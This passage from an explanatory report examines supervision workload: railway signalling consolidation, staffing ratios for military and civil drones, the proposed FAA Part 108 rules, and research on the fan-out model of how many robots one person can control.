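With two more trains in 15 minutes, the manager went from having enough spare capacity to having very little. Marshall and Murphy set the sustainable limit at four trains in 15 minutes, or 16 an hour. They would accept a peak of six if no more than ten followed in the next 45 minutes. They called the limit conservative because the managers did not know the timetable and the panel drawing was back to front. However, four trains in 15 minutes was given a rating of 5, defined as tolerable but in need of reduction, and the limit is based on only a few ratings by three people.

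It also applies only when everything works. For almost any single failure, such as a faulty set of points or a broken barrier, the managers in the first stage predicted a workload of 9 or more for as long as the fault lasted. Part of the extra work would be talking to drivers, contractors and staff on the ground, and the delays would upset the timetable for a long time. The managers thought that more people in the box would not have reduced the load, because only the signaller knew the whole situation.

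RAIB criticised the official toolkit on similar grounds. Signallers' own ratings can capture mental effort, but only at existing workstations. The methods used to predict workload at new workstations are poor at predicting mental effort, so planners may underestimate it. ORR knows of merged workstations that left a signaller with an unmanageable workload, and Network Rail had to take temporary measures until it found a lasting solution. In 2020 RAIB recommended better ways to predict mental workload, but five years later ORR still considered the recommendation unfulfilled.

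Wright and Lee's *Making the Invisible Visible* describes a tool that calculates the complexity of a signaller's task from the timetable. For one panel, it predicted that a new pattern of services would make the task 353% more complex. The signallers had already objected to the timetable but could not prove their point. Network Rail then assigned an extra person to help at that panel, and the workload stayed manageable.

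### What a larger area gains and risks

The best argument for consolidation is that delays spread. A late train occupies a platform that another train needs, which makes that train late too. Network Rail Consulting attributed 60% of all delay to such knock-on effects. The business case for new traffic management software assumed that it could cut them by 20%, which would reduce total delay by 12%. Rail Engineer gives the example of trains that waited outside York for an occupied platform while other platforms stood empty. To change the platform, the signaller had to ask Network Rail's controller, who asked the train company's controller, who asked the station staff. By the time the answer came back, the train had usually stopped. Signallers and controllers working in one room from the same predictions could agree on a platform before the train arrived.

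Signallers can coordinate better without each covering more track. A control centre could bring them together, leave each with the same area as before, and still achieve much of the improvement in punctuality. But it would lose most of the wage savings, and the promised £250 million a year depended on cutting about 4,000 jobs.

The argument for sharing staff between desks is weaker than the mathematics of the weaving shed suggests, because signallers can't simply move to the next desk. Network Rail regards people who leave its signalling schools as "trained but not competent" until they have learned a particular location. Some centres have moved the level crossings to a separate desk with its own signaller. This reduces the load on the main panel, but signallers told RAIB that it also gave them less control and more coordinating to do. At Lincoln, the managers who tried a separate crossing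 keeper worried that the keeper would be bored.

Signallers need local knowledge, and ORR lists its loss as a risk of moving control to a distant centre. In 2015 the signaller at Marshbrook, a lever-frame box in Shropshire, thought a tractor driver was calling from a crossing six miles from the actual one. A train passed just after the tractor had cleared the line. A workstation that covers many more crossings than a small box gives a signaller more chances to make this mistake.

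Finally, a whole centre can fail. Trouble in one lever-frame box affects a few miles of track, while the original plan gave York the whole of the East Coast Main Line in England as well as the north-east. ORR therefore expects contingency plans for fires, power cuts, cyber-attacks and system failures. The Manchester centre has blast-proofing and several power supplies, and its designers considered handing control to another building in an emergency. According to Rail Engineer, the data links for this are not especially difficult. It is harder to have enough signallers there who know the area, and fewer will be available as the workforce shrinks.

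## Drones: from several people per aircraft to one pilot for many, 1990s to 2026

Weavers and signallers already looked after several machines each when owners began asking for more, but military drones started with several people per aircraft. The Predator, a propeller-driven surveillance aircraft that the US Air Force began flying in the 1990s, needed at least two people on the ground for each aircraft in the air, a pilot to fly it and a sensor operator to aim the camera. General William Fraser, then the service's vice chief of staff, told reporters in 2009 that such aircraft were unmanned in name only, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*. For robots in general, *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, gives a range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

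### The people around one Predator

The crew soon grew to three. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes a mission intelligence coordinator, a post the Air Force created because pilots and sensor operators had more and more information to combine. In many squadrons all three sit in the same control station, often thousands of miles from the aircraft. A separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, and analysts at other sites turn the video into intelligence.

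Software can take off and land a drone, fly it along a route to the target area, and keep it circling there. The Air Force planned to automate these tasks first, along with changes of course to avoid traffic and bad weather. But someone still had to decide where to point the camera, work out what it showed, talk to soldiers on the ground and decide whether to fire.

Better cameras added to this work. *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Mathewson, 2009), a briefing from the Air Force's drone task force, shows the Predator following a single target. The larger Reaper was to carry a wide-area sensor that could supply 13 separate video views, and later 65. One analyst could hardly watch 65 videos, even though one pilot could still fly the aircraft. The Air Force was looking for ways to automate the analysis too, because it could not train analysts fast enough.

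The U.S. Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock. A patrol needs more than one aircraft because each has to fly out and back. The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which replaced the 2009 plan, set a target of 65 Predator and Reaper patrols by May 2014. It projected that the drone workforce, including aircrew, intelligence staff and maintenance, would grow from 2,100 people in 2005 to 9,900 in 2017. If the number of patrols stayed at 65, that would be about 150 workers per patrol.

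Only about ten of those 150 people would be pilots, going by Mathewson's briefing. If each pilot handled twice as many patrols, each patrol would need five fewer people, a saving of about 3%. That still mattered because pilots were scarce and slow to train. In 2009 the service was about 100 pilots short and wanted more than 1,100 crews within three to five years.

### One pilot, four aircraft

In September 2005, the Air Force tested multi-aircraft control, equipment that let one pilot control several Predators. DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes four days of tests over southern Nevada, in which one pilot controlled two Predators on the first two days and four on the next two. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*, the pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled.

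Each Predator kept its own sensor operator. Four aircraft would normally have needed four pilots and four sensor operators. With one pilot flying all four, the crew shrank only from eight people to five.

The U.S. Air Force said that by 2009 crews had flown thousands of combat hours with multi-aircraft control. Pilots still normally flew one aircraft each. The service wanted to fit improved equipment to the last seven to ten control stations on the production line. It intended to have one pilot fly up to four aircraft only in what it called benign operations.

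Mathewson's briefing set out what this could save. It compared the system to a container port, where an old-fashioned harbour has four operators for each crane and an automated one has a single operator for six cranes. For drones, the projection covered 50 patrols:

| | Pilots for patrols | Pilots for aircraft in transit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft per pilot | 500 | 70 | 570 |
| Multi-aircraft control | 250 | 0 | 250 |
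| Multi-aircraft control, half the patrols automated | 150 | 0 | 150 |

These figures include all pilots employed, even those off duty. In the second row, each control station runs two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with some capacity left for a surge. The 50 patrols would need 25 pilots on duty at a time. If seven more aircraft were in transit, as in the first row, each pilot on duty would supervise an average of about 2.3 aircraft (57 divided by 25). The briefing's headline was that one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, but its staffing plan assumed little more than half that number.

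A planner might hesitate to give one pilot more patrols because several aircraft can need attention at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that each aircraft on patrol needs the pilot's full attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others. With two patrols, both aircraft need the pilot at once 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day. With four patrols, at least two aircraft need the pilot at once 5% of the time, or 75 minutes a day. If each aircraft needs full attention three tenths of the time, these conflicts total about two hours a day with two patrols and more than eight hours with four.

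A mill loses some cloth to such an overlap, but over a battlefield it could leave soldiers waiting for help. Demands on the pilot also aren't independent there, since one battle can make several aircraft busy at once. Having one pilot supervise several aircraft is much better suited to flights to and from the target area, on which mission crews could spend several hours per aircraft.

Progress was still slow. In 2014, nine years after the four-Predator test, the U.S. Air Force still listed a workstation for controlling several aircraft in transit as a future development, and said the use of multi-aircraft control depended on the mission and the environment. In September 2019, a director at General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper, told the defence publication Janes that the company had developed a multi-aircraft system several years earlier but that it "was not adopted". This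 is hard to reconcile with thousands of combat hours, unless he meant that the system never became standard equipment or was talking about a later version. By then the company was offering a new system, again for transit and routine surveillance.

The staff shortage continued. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the Air Force had been short of drone instructors since 2016. The Air Force had also understated how many it needed because it based the number on an old training course.

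The special operations branch took the next big step on 6 December 2023, when a standard crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three Reapers, as Roza (2024) reported in *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*. This time there were fewer sensor operators per aircraft, as well as fewer pilots.

| | Crew | Aircraft | Crew per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
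| Standard Predator crew | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four-Predator test, 2005 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Three-Reaper flight, 2023 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The table leaves out intelligence coordinators, analysts and mechanics. It also compares two demonstrations with everyday practice, so the last row does not mean that one crew now routinely operates three Reapers.

The purpose had also changed. Earlier plans aimed to use fewer pilots on quiet missions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the special operations branch wants crews to control several Reapers and other drones with less equipment, so that they can work where an enemy threatens both the aircraft and their radio links. If a pilot loses contact with one of the aircraft, it has to handle any problems on its own. In 2014 the Air Force said that a drone should then diagnose its own faults and go through the same checklist a pilot would, but that this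 required more autonomy than its aircraft had at the time.

### Civil drones and the people who watch the sky

Small civil drones in the United States also started with at least one person each. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says the ban on one person operating several aircraft limits parcel delivery, farming, firefighting and infrastructure inspection. It did the study to help the FAA write rules for one pilot with many drones.

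A second rule can require even more people per drone. The pilot, or a chain of observers, must keep the drone in sight for the whole flight unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this is a serious restriction after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. If an observer can follow a small drone for two miles, inspecting a 30-mile power line with one drone takes 15 observers, all watching for other aircraft and obstacles.

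Before one person can supervise many drones, an operator has to remove the need to fly each one by hand and to watch it. The route is the easiest part to automate. Software can plan it before take-off, keep it clear of buildings and masts, and check that it doesn't conflict with the routes of the operator's other drones. The drone then follows the plan, and the supervisor has nothing to do unless something changes.

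When something changes, the supervisor picks from a few fixed commands, such as hold, return or land. Choosing one takes seconds, and the drone then carries it out by itself. Steering the drone home by hand could take minutes, during which the supervisor could not attend to any other drone. Fixed commands also work despite radio delays that would make flying by hand difficult.

The built-in return or landing matters most, because a drone that waits in the air uses up its battery, whereas a stopped loom can wait all afternoon. Suppose one person supervises 20 delivery drones, each flight lasts 15 minutes, and one flight in 40 needs 90 seconds of attention. The fleet makes 80 flights an hour, and two of them need attention, which takes the supervisor three minutes in total. That is a utilisation of 5%, so a span of 20 looks very easy.

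When a storm arrives, all 20 drones need attention at once. If the supervisor deals with them one by one, the last drone waits 28.5 minutes, almost twice the length of its flight, and its battery may well run out before then. If each drone automatically turns back or lands when the wind exceeds a limit, none has to wait. A single command that recalls the whole fleet would also work, provided the drones have enough places to land. The average workload gives almost no indication of whether the operator has made such arrangements.

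This kind of automation helps explain why Wing's staff had almost the same workload with 24 launch sites as with 10. Those staff were still pilots, but the FAA has since proposed allowing people who aren't pilots to do this supervision.

### The proposed American rule

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules known as Part 108 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The rules would replace case-by-case waivers with a regular route to approval for drones that fly out of sight.

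In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), the FAA reasons that a pilot on board an aircraft is responsible for its control and safety from the flight deck, but that a highly autonomous drone changes that role. It therefore proposed not to require a pilot's certificate. DroneXL describes the flights the FAA has in mind as mostly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising them.

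Dropping the certificate would make a fleet cheaper to staff but more dependent on its automation. A trained pilot might be able to take control of a drone that misbehaves in an unexpected way, but a supervisor without that training has only the commands the designers provided, so those commands need to cover nearly everything that can go wrong.

DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that operators could apply for a permit or a certificate. Permits are for lower-risk work, such as delivering parcels with drones of up to 55 pounds or treating crops with drones of up to 1,320 pounds. They limit aircraft weight, fleet size and how densely populated the land below may be.

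Limiting the number of drones a company can fly does not limit how many each person supervises. Under a hypothetical cap of 50 drones, a company could put ten supervisors on duty with five drones each, or one supervisor in charge of all 50. The cap restricts how much harm one company's mistake can do, which may matter more to people on the ground, but it does not guarantee that anyone has time to respond to a problem.

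Under the most disputed part of the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. There would be exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, for busy controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas.

This is partly an argument about who replaces the observers. Software can steer a drone around an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but an aircraft that doesn't is much harder to detect and requires a camera, radar or a person. The proposed rule would shift some of that burden to the other aircraft's pilot, who may not be able to spot a small drone in time. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on right of way and the broadcasting equipment. Congress's auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning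 for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted at the time that the rule's contents were not public. The review was still continuing on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for publishing the rule. Until the rule takes effect, operators of most commercial drones still need individual waivers to fly them out of sight.

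### Swarms and separate flights

News reports often describe one person controlling a swarm of drones, which is a different job from supervising many deliveries. In its 2009 plan, the U.S. Air Force defined a swarm as a group of partly autonomous aircraft that a single operator monitors. The drones share a radio network, avoid one another and choose which of them handles each request. If the operator asks for pictures of a bridge, the network sends whichever drone is best placed.

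The operator's work therefore depends mainly on the number of requests, not on the number of drones. Doubling the swarm from 20 to 40 might add no work, and if one drone drops out, another can take its place. Forty deliveries, by contrast, are separate jobs, each with its own route, customer and landing spot. If one drone cannot land because of a dog in the garden, the other 39 are no help. When counting machines per operator, a well-coordinated swarm is therefore closer to one unit with many parts than to many units.

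A swarm can need fewer people because several operators would get in each other's way. The Air Force gave the example of guarding the perimeter of a base with small drones. If each drone had its own operator, the operators would have to keep talking to each other to avoid collisions and gaps in coverage. One person directing all the drones wouldn't have to do this, but a wrong instruction can send the whole group to the wrong place, while a wrong instruction to a delivery drone affects one parcel.

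Drones that coordinate with each other take less work to supervise, but arming them adds some of that work back. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker describes a future pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones that mostly run themselves, while a human still makes the decisions about airstrikes. If such a fleet finds ten possible targets, a human could have to make ten separate decisions, however well the drones coordinate their flying.

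The Air Force is now putting most of its effort into drones that accompany fighter jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* reports that on 16 June 2026 the service chose General Atomics and Anduril to produce them, with the first due in service before the 2030s. Frank Kendall, as Air Force Secretary, suggested one to five drones per crewed fighter, according to Defense Daily. The Air Force Research Laboratory described a training event in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two drones.

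These supervisors also have their own aircraft to fly, possibly in combat, so they can give the drones only part of their attention. The U.S. Air Force compared the arrangement to a flight leader directing a formation of four, and said the supervisor gives the drones tasks rather than flying them. But in an ordinary formation, the other three aircraft have pilots who handle their own emergencies.

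## Models of how many robots one person can control, 2003 to 2025

A test flight with four Predators does little to help a designer estimate how many robots of another kind one person could handle. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah looked for a formula. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) proposed *fan-out*, an estimate of the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Much of the later research corrects their formula.

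### The fan-out formula

Suppose a supervisor sends a robot across a field towards a target and then ignores it. The robot does well at first, but eventually it drifts off course or gets stuck behind a tree. *Neglect time* is how long the supervisor can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor then needs to bring it back to that level, including the time to work out what is wrong.

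If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 20, a supervisor who has just dealt with one robot has 60 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough for three other robots at 20 seconds each, so one person can handle four. In general:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich derived fan-out from the share of attention each robot takes. In the example, a robot needs 20 seconds out of every 80, or a quarter of the supervisor's time, so four robots take all of it. Fan-out is therefore the number of robots at which the supervisor's utilisation reaches 100%.

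For the looms in the earlier example, which ran for an hour and took three minutes to fix, fan-out is 60/3 + 1 = 21. If 21 such looms stop at random, the queue model gives an average wait of nine and a half minutes. The fan-out formula includes no waiting time because it assumes each machine needs help just as the supervisor becomes free.

A designer can raise fan-out by making the robot more independent or quicker to instruct, but these goals can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could reason for itself for a long time but accepted instructions only in formal logic. Writing the instructions might take more time than the extra independence saved.

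### Eight racers with 18 robots each

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. To measure neglect time, they first gave a robot a random goal and timed how long it kept making progress. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. People redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, gave it short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones, and sometimes watched it while it was moving well.

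Olsen and Wood therefore redefined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. If a robot keeps working while the supervisor deals with it, activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time, and the two formulas agree. If it stands still, as a loom does during a repair, the new formula gives 20 looms instead of 21, because it excludes the loom being repaired.

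Interaction time was harder to measure, because people spend much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected the first two steps to take longer with more robots, so interaction time would depend on the number of robots as well as limit it.

The researchers tested the formula indirectly, using three types of robot with identical controls. If the formula was right, dividing activity time by the measured fan-out should give about the same interaction time for all three. They measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were moving on average. Some early participants made little effort, so the researchers held races with cash prizes. Eight people each ran eight races, using 18 robots to find ten targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored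 it. The researchers then repeated the competition with fewer obstacles.

| Type of robot | Robots moving, 35% obstacles | Robots moving, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The calculated interaction times did not differ significantly between the robot types, which supports the formula. With a smaller display that required scrolling, the number of path-planning robots in motion fell from 5.1 to 4.0, because each of the same robots took more effort to direct.

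Even with the best robots and the easier maze, people kept only about half of the 18 moving. Extra robots can also stop helping for reasons unrelated to the person. In early trials all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, and towards the end of a search there was little left for them to do. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation.

They also varied the robots' speed. At the lowest speed, people kept an average of 4.4 bouncing robots moving, compared with 1.6 at five times that speed. But the 1.6 fast robots together travelled almost twice as far per minute as the 4.4 slow ones, so a designer who cared only about fan-out would choose the robots that covered less ground.

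### Robots that wait for help

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. Their formula is:

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. WTI is the time a vehicle waits while the supervisor works on its problem. It is already part of interaction time, so the inner brackets do not mean multiplication. WT is the sum of two other kinds of waiting:

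WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

WTQ is the time a vehicle waits in the queue while the supervisor deals with another vehicle. WTSA is the time it waits because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help. In the example with 60 seconds of neglect time and 20 of interaction time, a total wait of 10 seconds lowers fan-out from four to three, and a wait of 40 seconds lowers it to two.

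Twelve people, nine of them with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 in the other. Each participant used one of four displays: a table of text, a timeline, a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods, or a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

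Loss of situation awareness caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds during interactions and 35 in the queue. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. People who received recommendations did especially badly in the busier session because they became so absorbed in improving the future schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate help.

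Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also counted a wait as lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the participant was taking no action, which would have included time spent thinking about the problem.

Another weakness of the formula is that it counts time in a queue as work for the supervisor. With twenty looms, the average wait was 8.3 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 60/(3 + 8.3) + 1, or about six, even though one attendant kept nearly 17 looms running. With ten looms, the wait was 1.9 minutes, and the same formula gives 13. Cummings and Mitchell meant their result as a cautious upper limit. That caution makes much more sense for a drone, which may fly into danger while it waits, than for a loom.

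### Acceptable performance

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured how a robot's performance declines when people ignore it and recovers when they return. Forty students guided a simulated robot through mazes, while arithmetic problems and a second robot took their attention away from it. They steered the robot with a joystick, told it what to do at the next junction, or gave it a list of points to visit. After 30 seconds alone, a robot with a list still worked at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two forms of control had almost stopped.

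If 40% performance is good enough, the supervisor can leave the robot with a list for at least half a minute and look after others, but if the job requires 80%, the same robot needs attention much sooner. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the required level of performance is given with it.

The robot's surroundings matter too. Eight experienced users repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building. The list still let users neglect the robot for longer, but its advantage was smaller because the robot often misjudged its position. While someone was attending to it, the robot performed better with junction-by-junction instructions.

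The researchers then used measurements from 13 people with one or two robots to predict how 24 others would do with three. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the simpler controls, people finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people spread the robots out and waited for a target to appear near one of them.

The prediction had treated the robots as independent. Sharing the work made supervision easier here, but it can also make supervision harder. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* notes that the fan-out metric applies to independent robots, where the supervisor's work grows in proportion to their number. If the robots have to coordinate and the supervisor manages the coordination, the work grows faster than proportionally.

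### The most robots and the best result

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people control teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, each for eight minutes. The task was to collect up to 22 objects from an unfamiliar maze. For each object, the person had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a camera image. When time ran out, the maze blew up and destroyed any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost, which gave people a reason not to send out every robot they had.

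The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. But people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, and the best results came with four to six. The best team size also depends on what a robot is worth. If a robot were worth ten objects, a smaller team would probably be best, but if robots were disposable, a larger team would make sense.

People don't necessarily limit themselves to the number of robots they control best. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, reported a similar study with 16 people, who also did best with four to six robots. When given eight, they could have left two outside the maze, but only three people held any back. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute hurrying them out, often carrying nothing.

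Crandall and Cummings also used their data to test four ways of predicting the best team size. They found neglect time depended heavily on the number of robots. People with two robots kept correcting the robots' routes, while people with eight usually left a robot alone until it reached its goal. People with larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, so the trips took longer.

As a result, the original fan-out formula gave an answer between four and six only with measurements from teams of six or eight robots. Counting active robots gave a reasonable answer of about four, but only with teams of eight. The formula with wait times gave more consistent answers, but they were too low. A method based on the performance curves from the 2005 study predicted three robots from most team sizes and five from one team size. None of the four methods was consistently right, and a designer who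 tested only teams of two would have learned little about how well one person could manage six robots.

### Choosing which robot to help

The order in which a supervisor helps the robots also affects how many they can handle. For teams of different robots, the 2005 study proposed a simple test: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a supervisor has these three robots:

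| Robot | Neglect time | Interaction time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| B | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| C | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |

Dealing with B and C takes 25 seconds, longer than A can wait, so the team fails the test. It fails only because the test allows each robot one turn per round. The supervisor could help all three robots in time by repeating the order A, B, A, C, so that A never waits more than 15 seconds.

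Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found mathematically and in simulations that scheduling and variation in neglect and interaction times can change the maximum team size. Her schedule gave priority to tasks that would return robots to independent work sooner. In a simulated survey, robots covered ground much faster with this schedule than when they were helped first come, first served.

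Mau also concluded that fan-out is a lower limit on the maximum team size, whereas Cummings and Mitchell considered it too high. The two claims are compatible because the maximum is higher if the aim is to use all of the supervisor's time than if it is to help every machine promptly. For example, when looms stop at random, an attendant with 21 of them is still idle about 13% of the time, so another loom would increase output, but it would also make every stopped loom wait longer.

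Crandall and colleagues calculated a strategy that a computer could use to choose robots in the eight-robot maze game, and predicted that following it would raise the average score by nearly three points. Twelve new participants played the game in three ways: choosing robots themselves, choosing with the computer's suggestions, and letting the computer choose. The average score was lowest when the computer chose, but the scores did not differ significantly.

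One reason was that people took about 1.6 seconds longer to deal with a robot the computer had chosen than with one they had chosen themselves, partly because they had to work out what the robot was doing. When the researchers put the longer times into their model, its predictions matched the results. They had already corrected the model for a new computer with a more sensitive scroll wheel, which cut the average time for finding a city from 20 seconds to 15.

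Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (2014), found similar problems when an alarm system directed people's attention. Their participants searched a simulated office building for victims and helped robots that had broken down. In the first experiment, 30 people with six robots worked without alarms, with all current alarms visible, or with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so the researchers expected the two alarm systems to work equally well. Delays in noticing breakdowns totaled 933 seconds per session for people who saw all the alarms, compared with 1,120 for those who saw one at a time and 1,210 for those without alarms.

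The second experiment had 30 people, eight robots and several types of breakdown. One system showed only the alarm with the shortest expected repair. In queueing theory, doing the shortest repair first completes the most repairs, so this system should have led to more repairs than letting people choose freely, unless they were already choosing that order.

| | Breakdowns fixed | Victims missed |
|---|---|---|
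| All alarms visible | 17.8 | 15 |
| Shortest repair first | 17.0 | 13 |
| In order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 |

People who chose for themselves did at least as well at repairs, but they overlooked more victims and reported more frustration. The number of victims found was about the same in all three conditions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who can't choose lose more time switching between robots and regaining awareness, or that they use the system less because it conflicts with their own plans. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. The theory that favours short repairs also treats repair time as fixed, but a person who has just helped one robot may be able to fix a nearby robot with a similar fault more quickly.

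These alarms were also unusually accurate, since the researchers had programmed the breakdowns and the software could identify them. A real robot may miss its own fault or report one that doesn't exist. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual fan-out model ignores false alarms. In the first example, each robot needs 20 seconds of attention in every 80. If it also raises one false alarm in that time, which takes five seconds to dismiss, it needs 25 seconds, and fan-out falls from four to 3.2.

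### What people think a robot can do

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated two things that neglect time mixes up, how long a robot can work alone and how long a person thinks it can. Olsen and Wood had met the same problem two decades earlier. In the new model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

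If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, the potential fan-out is four. A cautious supervisor who returns after 30 seconds can handle only 2.5 robots by the original formula. A supervisor with four robots who trusts each to work alone for 90 seconds leaves each one idle for 30 seconds per round. A more capable robot helps neither supervisor much unless they also get better at estimating how long it can work alone.

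*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room, built to measure those estimates, in which robots fetch keys and open locks. Players see a robot's progress only when they select it, and they estimate how long it will work before it needs them again. Timers based on those estimates count down on the screen. The software records how many robots are active each second, so the researchers can compare the prediction with the result.

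In the first study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) confirmed the improvement in a less predictable environment. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extended the model to commands for whole groups of robots. Group commands let one person manage more robots but make it harder to monitor and direct each one.

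The model is still difficult to use for planning because a designer can test how long a robot works alone before anyone buys it, but can only guess how long its future supervisors will trust it to do so. That time will probably also change as the supervisors gain experience.

### Spare capacity

A supervisor with as many robots as the fan-out formula allows has no time left for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell also cite the 70% limit on utilisation mentioned earlier. Under that limit, someone with a fan-out of four robots should have no more than 2.8, and someone with a fan-out of 21 looms no more than 14.

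Whetten and colleagues studied 48 people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, who used simulated robots to clear buildings of explosives. Half of the individuals and pairs had six robots that searched for bombs. The others also had eight robots that swept for mines. With only the six bomb robots, people in pairs each kept an average of 2.2 active, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. With all 14 robots, people in pairs felt less time pressure than people working alone, and each answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander.

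Whetten and colleagues concluded that the number of robots per person could fall by more than 35% without a loss of performance. That is true of each pair as a whole, but the second person added little to the mine search. Pairs found an average of 30.5 mines, and people working alone found 28. The researchers attribute the small gain to the task, because most of the mines were near the entrances and the rest were much harder to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence that spare capacity reduces strain and helps with side tasks than that it improves the main work.

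In their computer simulation the main work did improve, and the team did best when half of the supervisor's capacity was free. The simulated robots' performance gradually fell when they were left alone and rose with attention, so a supervisor with free time could return before a robot fell to the minimum acceptable level. Two supervisors with five robots each outperformed one supervisor with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication, but would cost twice as much in wages. The figure of one half depends on the model's assumptions, which leave out human error and any loss from switching between robots.

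It also depends on the robots benefiting from attention before a problem occurs. A loom running normally gains nothing from an early visit, so an operator's spare capacity only shortens the wait after a loom stops.

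## Switching attention between units and regaining awareness

The fan-out formula combines everything a supervisor does for a robot into one number, the interaction time. Much of that time passes before the supervisor gives any command. Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a delivery van and sends a request. The supervisor has to notice the alert, leave the current task, find out where the car is and what surrounds it, and understand how it got there before deciding whether it should go round the van. The supervisor then sends the instruction and returns to the earlier task.

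Acting quickly does not make up for failing to understand the situation first. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of cars that hand control back to a driver, points out that an alert can catch the driver's attention but leave too little time to work out what is happening. The driver can then start turning the wheel quickly but manoeuvre clumsily.

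Some of the steps take longer as the number of units grows:

| Step | With more units |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Slower if the supervisor has to scan every unit, about the same if one alarm covers them all |
| Leave the current task | The supervisor is more often in the middle of something |
| Orient to the unit | More units to tell apart |
| Understand how it got there | The supervisor last looked at it longer ago |
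| Decide and act | About the same, unless other units are waiting |
| Return | More unfinished tasks to remember |

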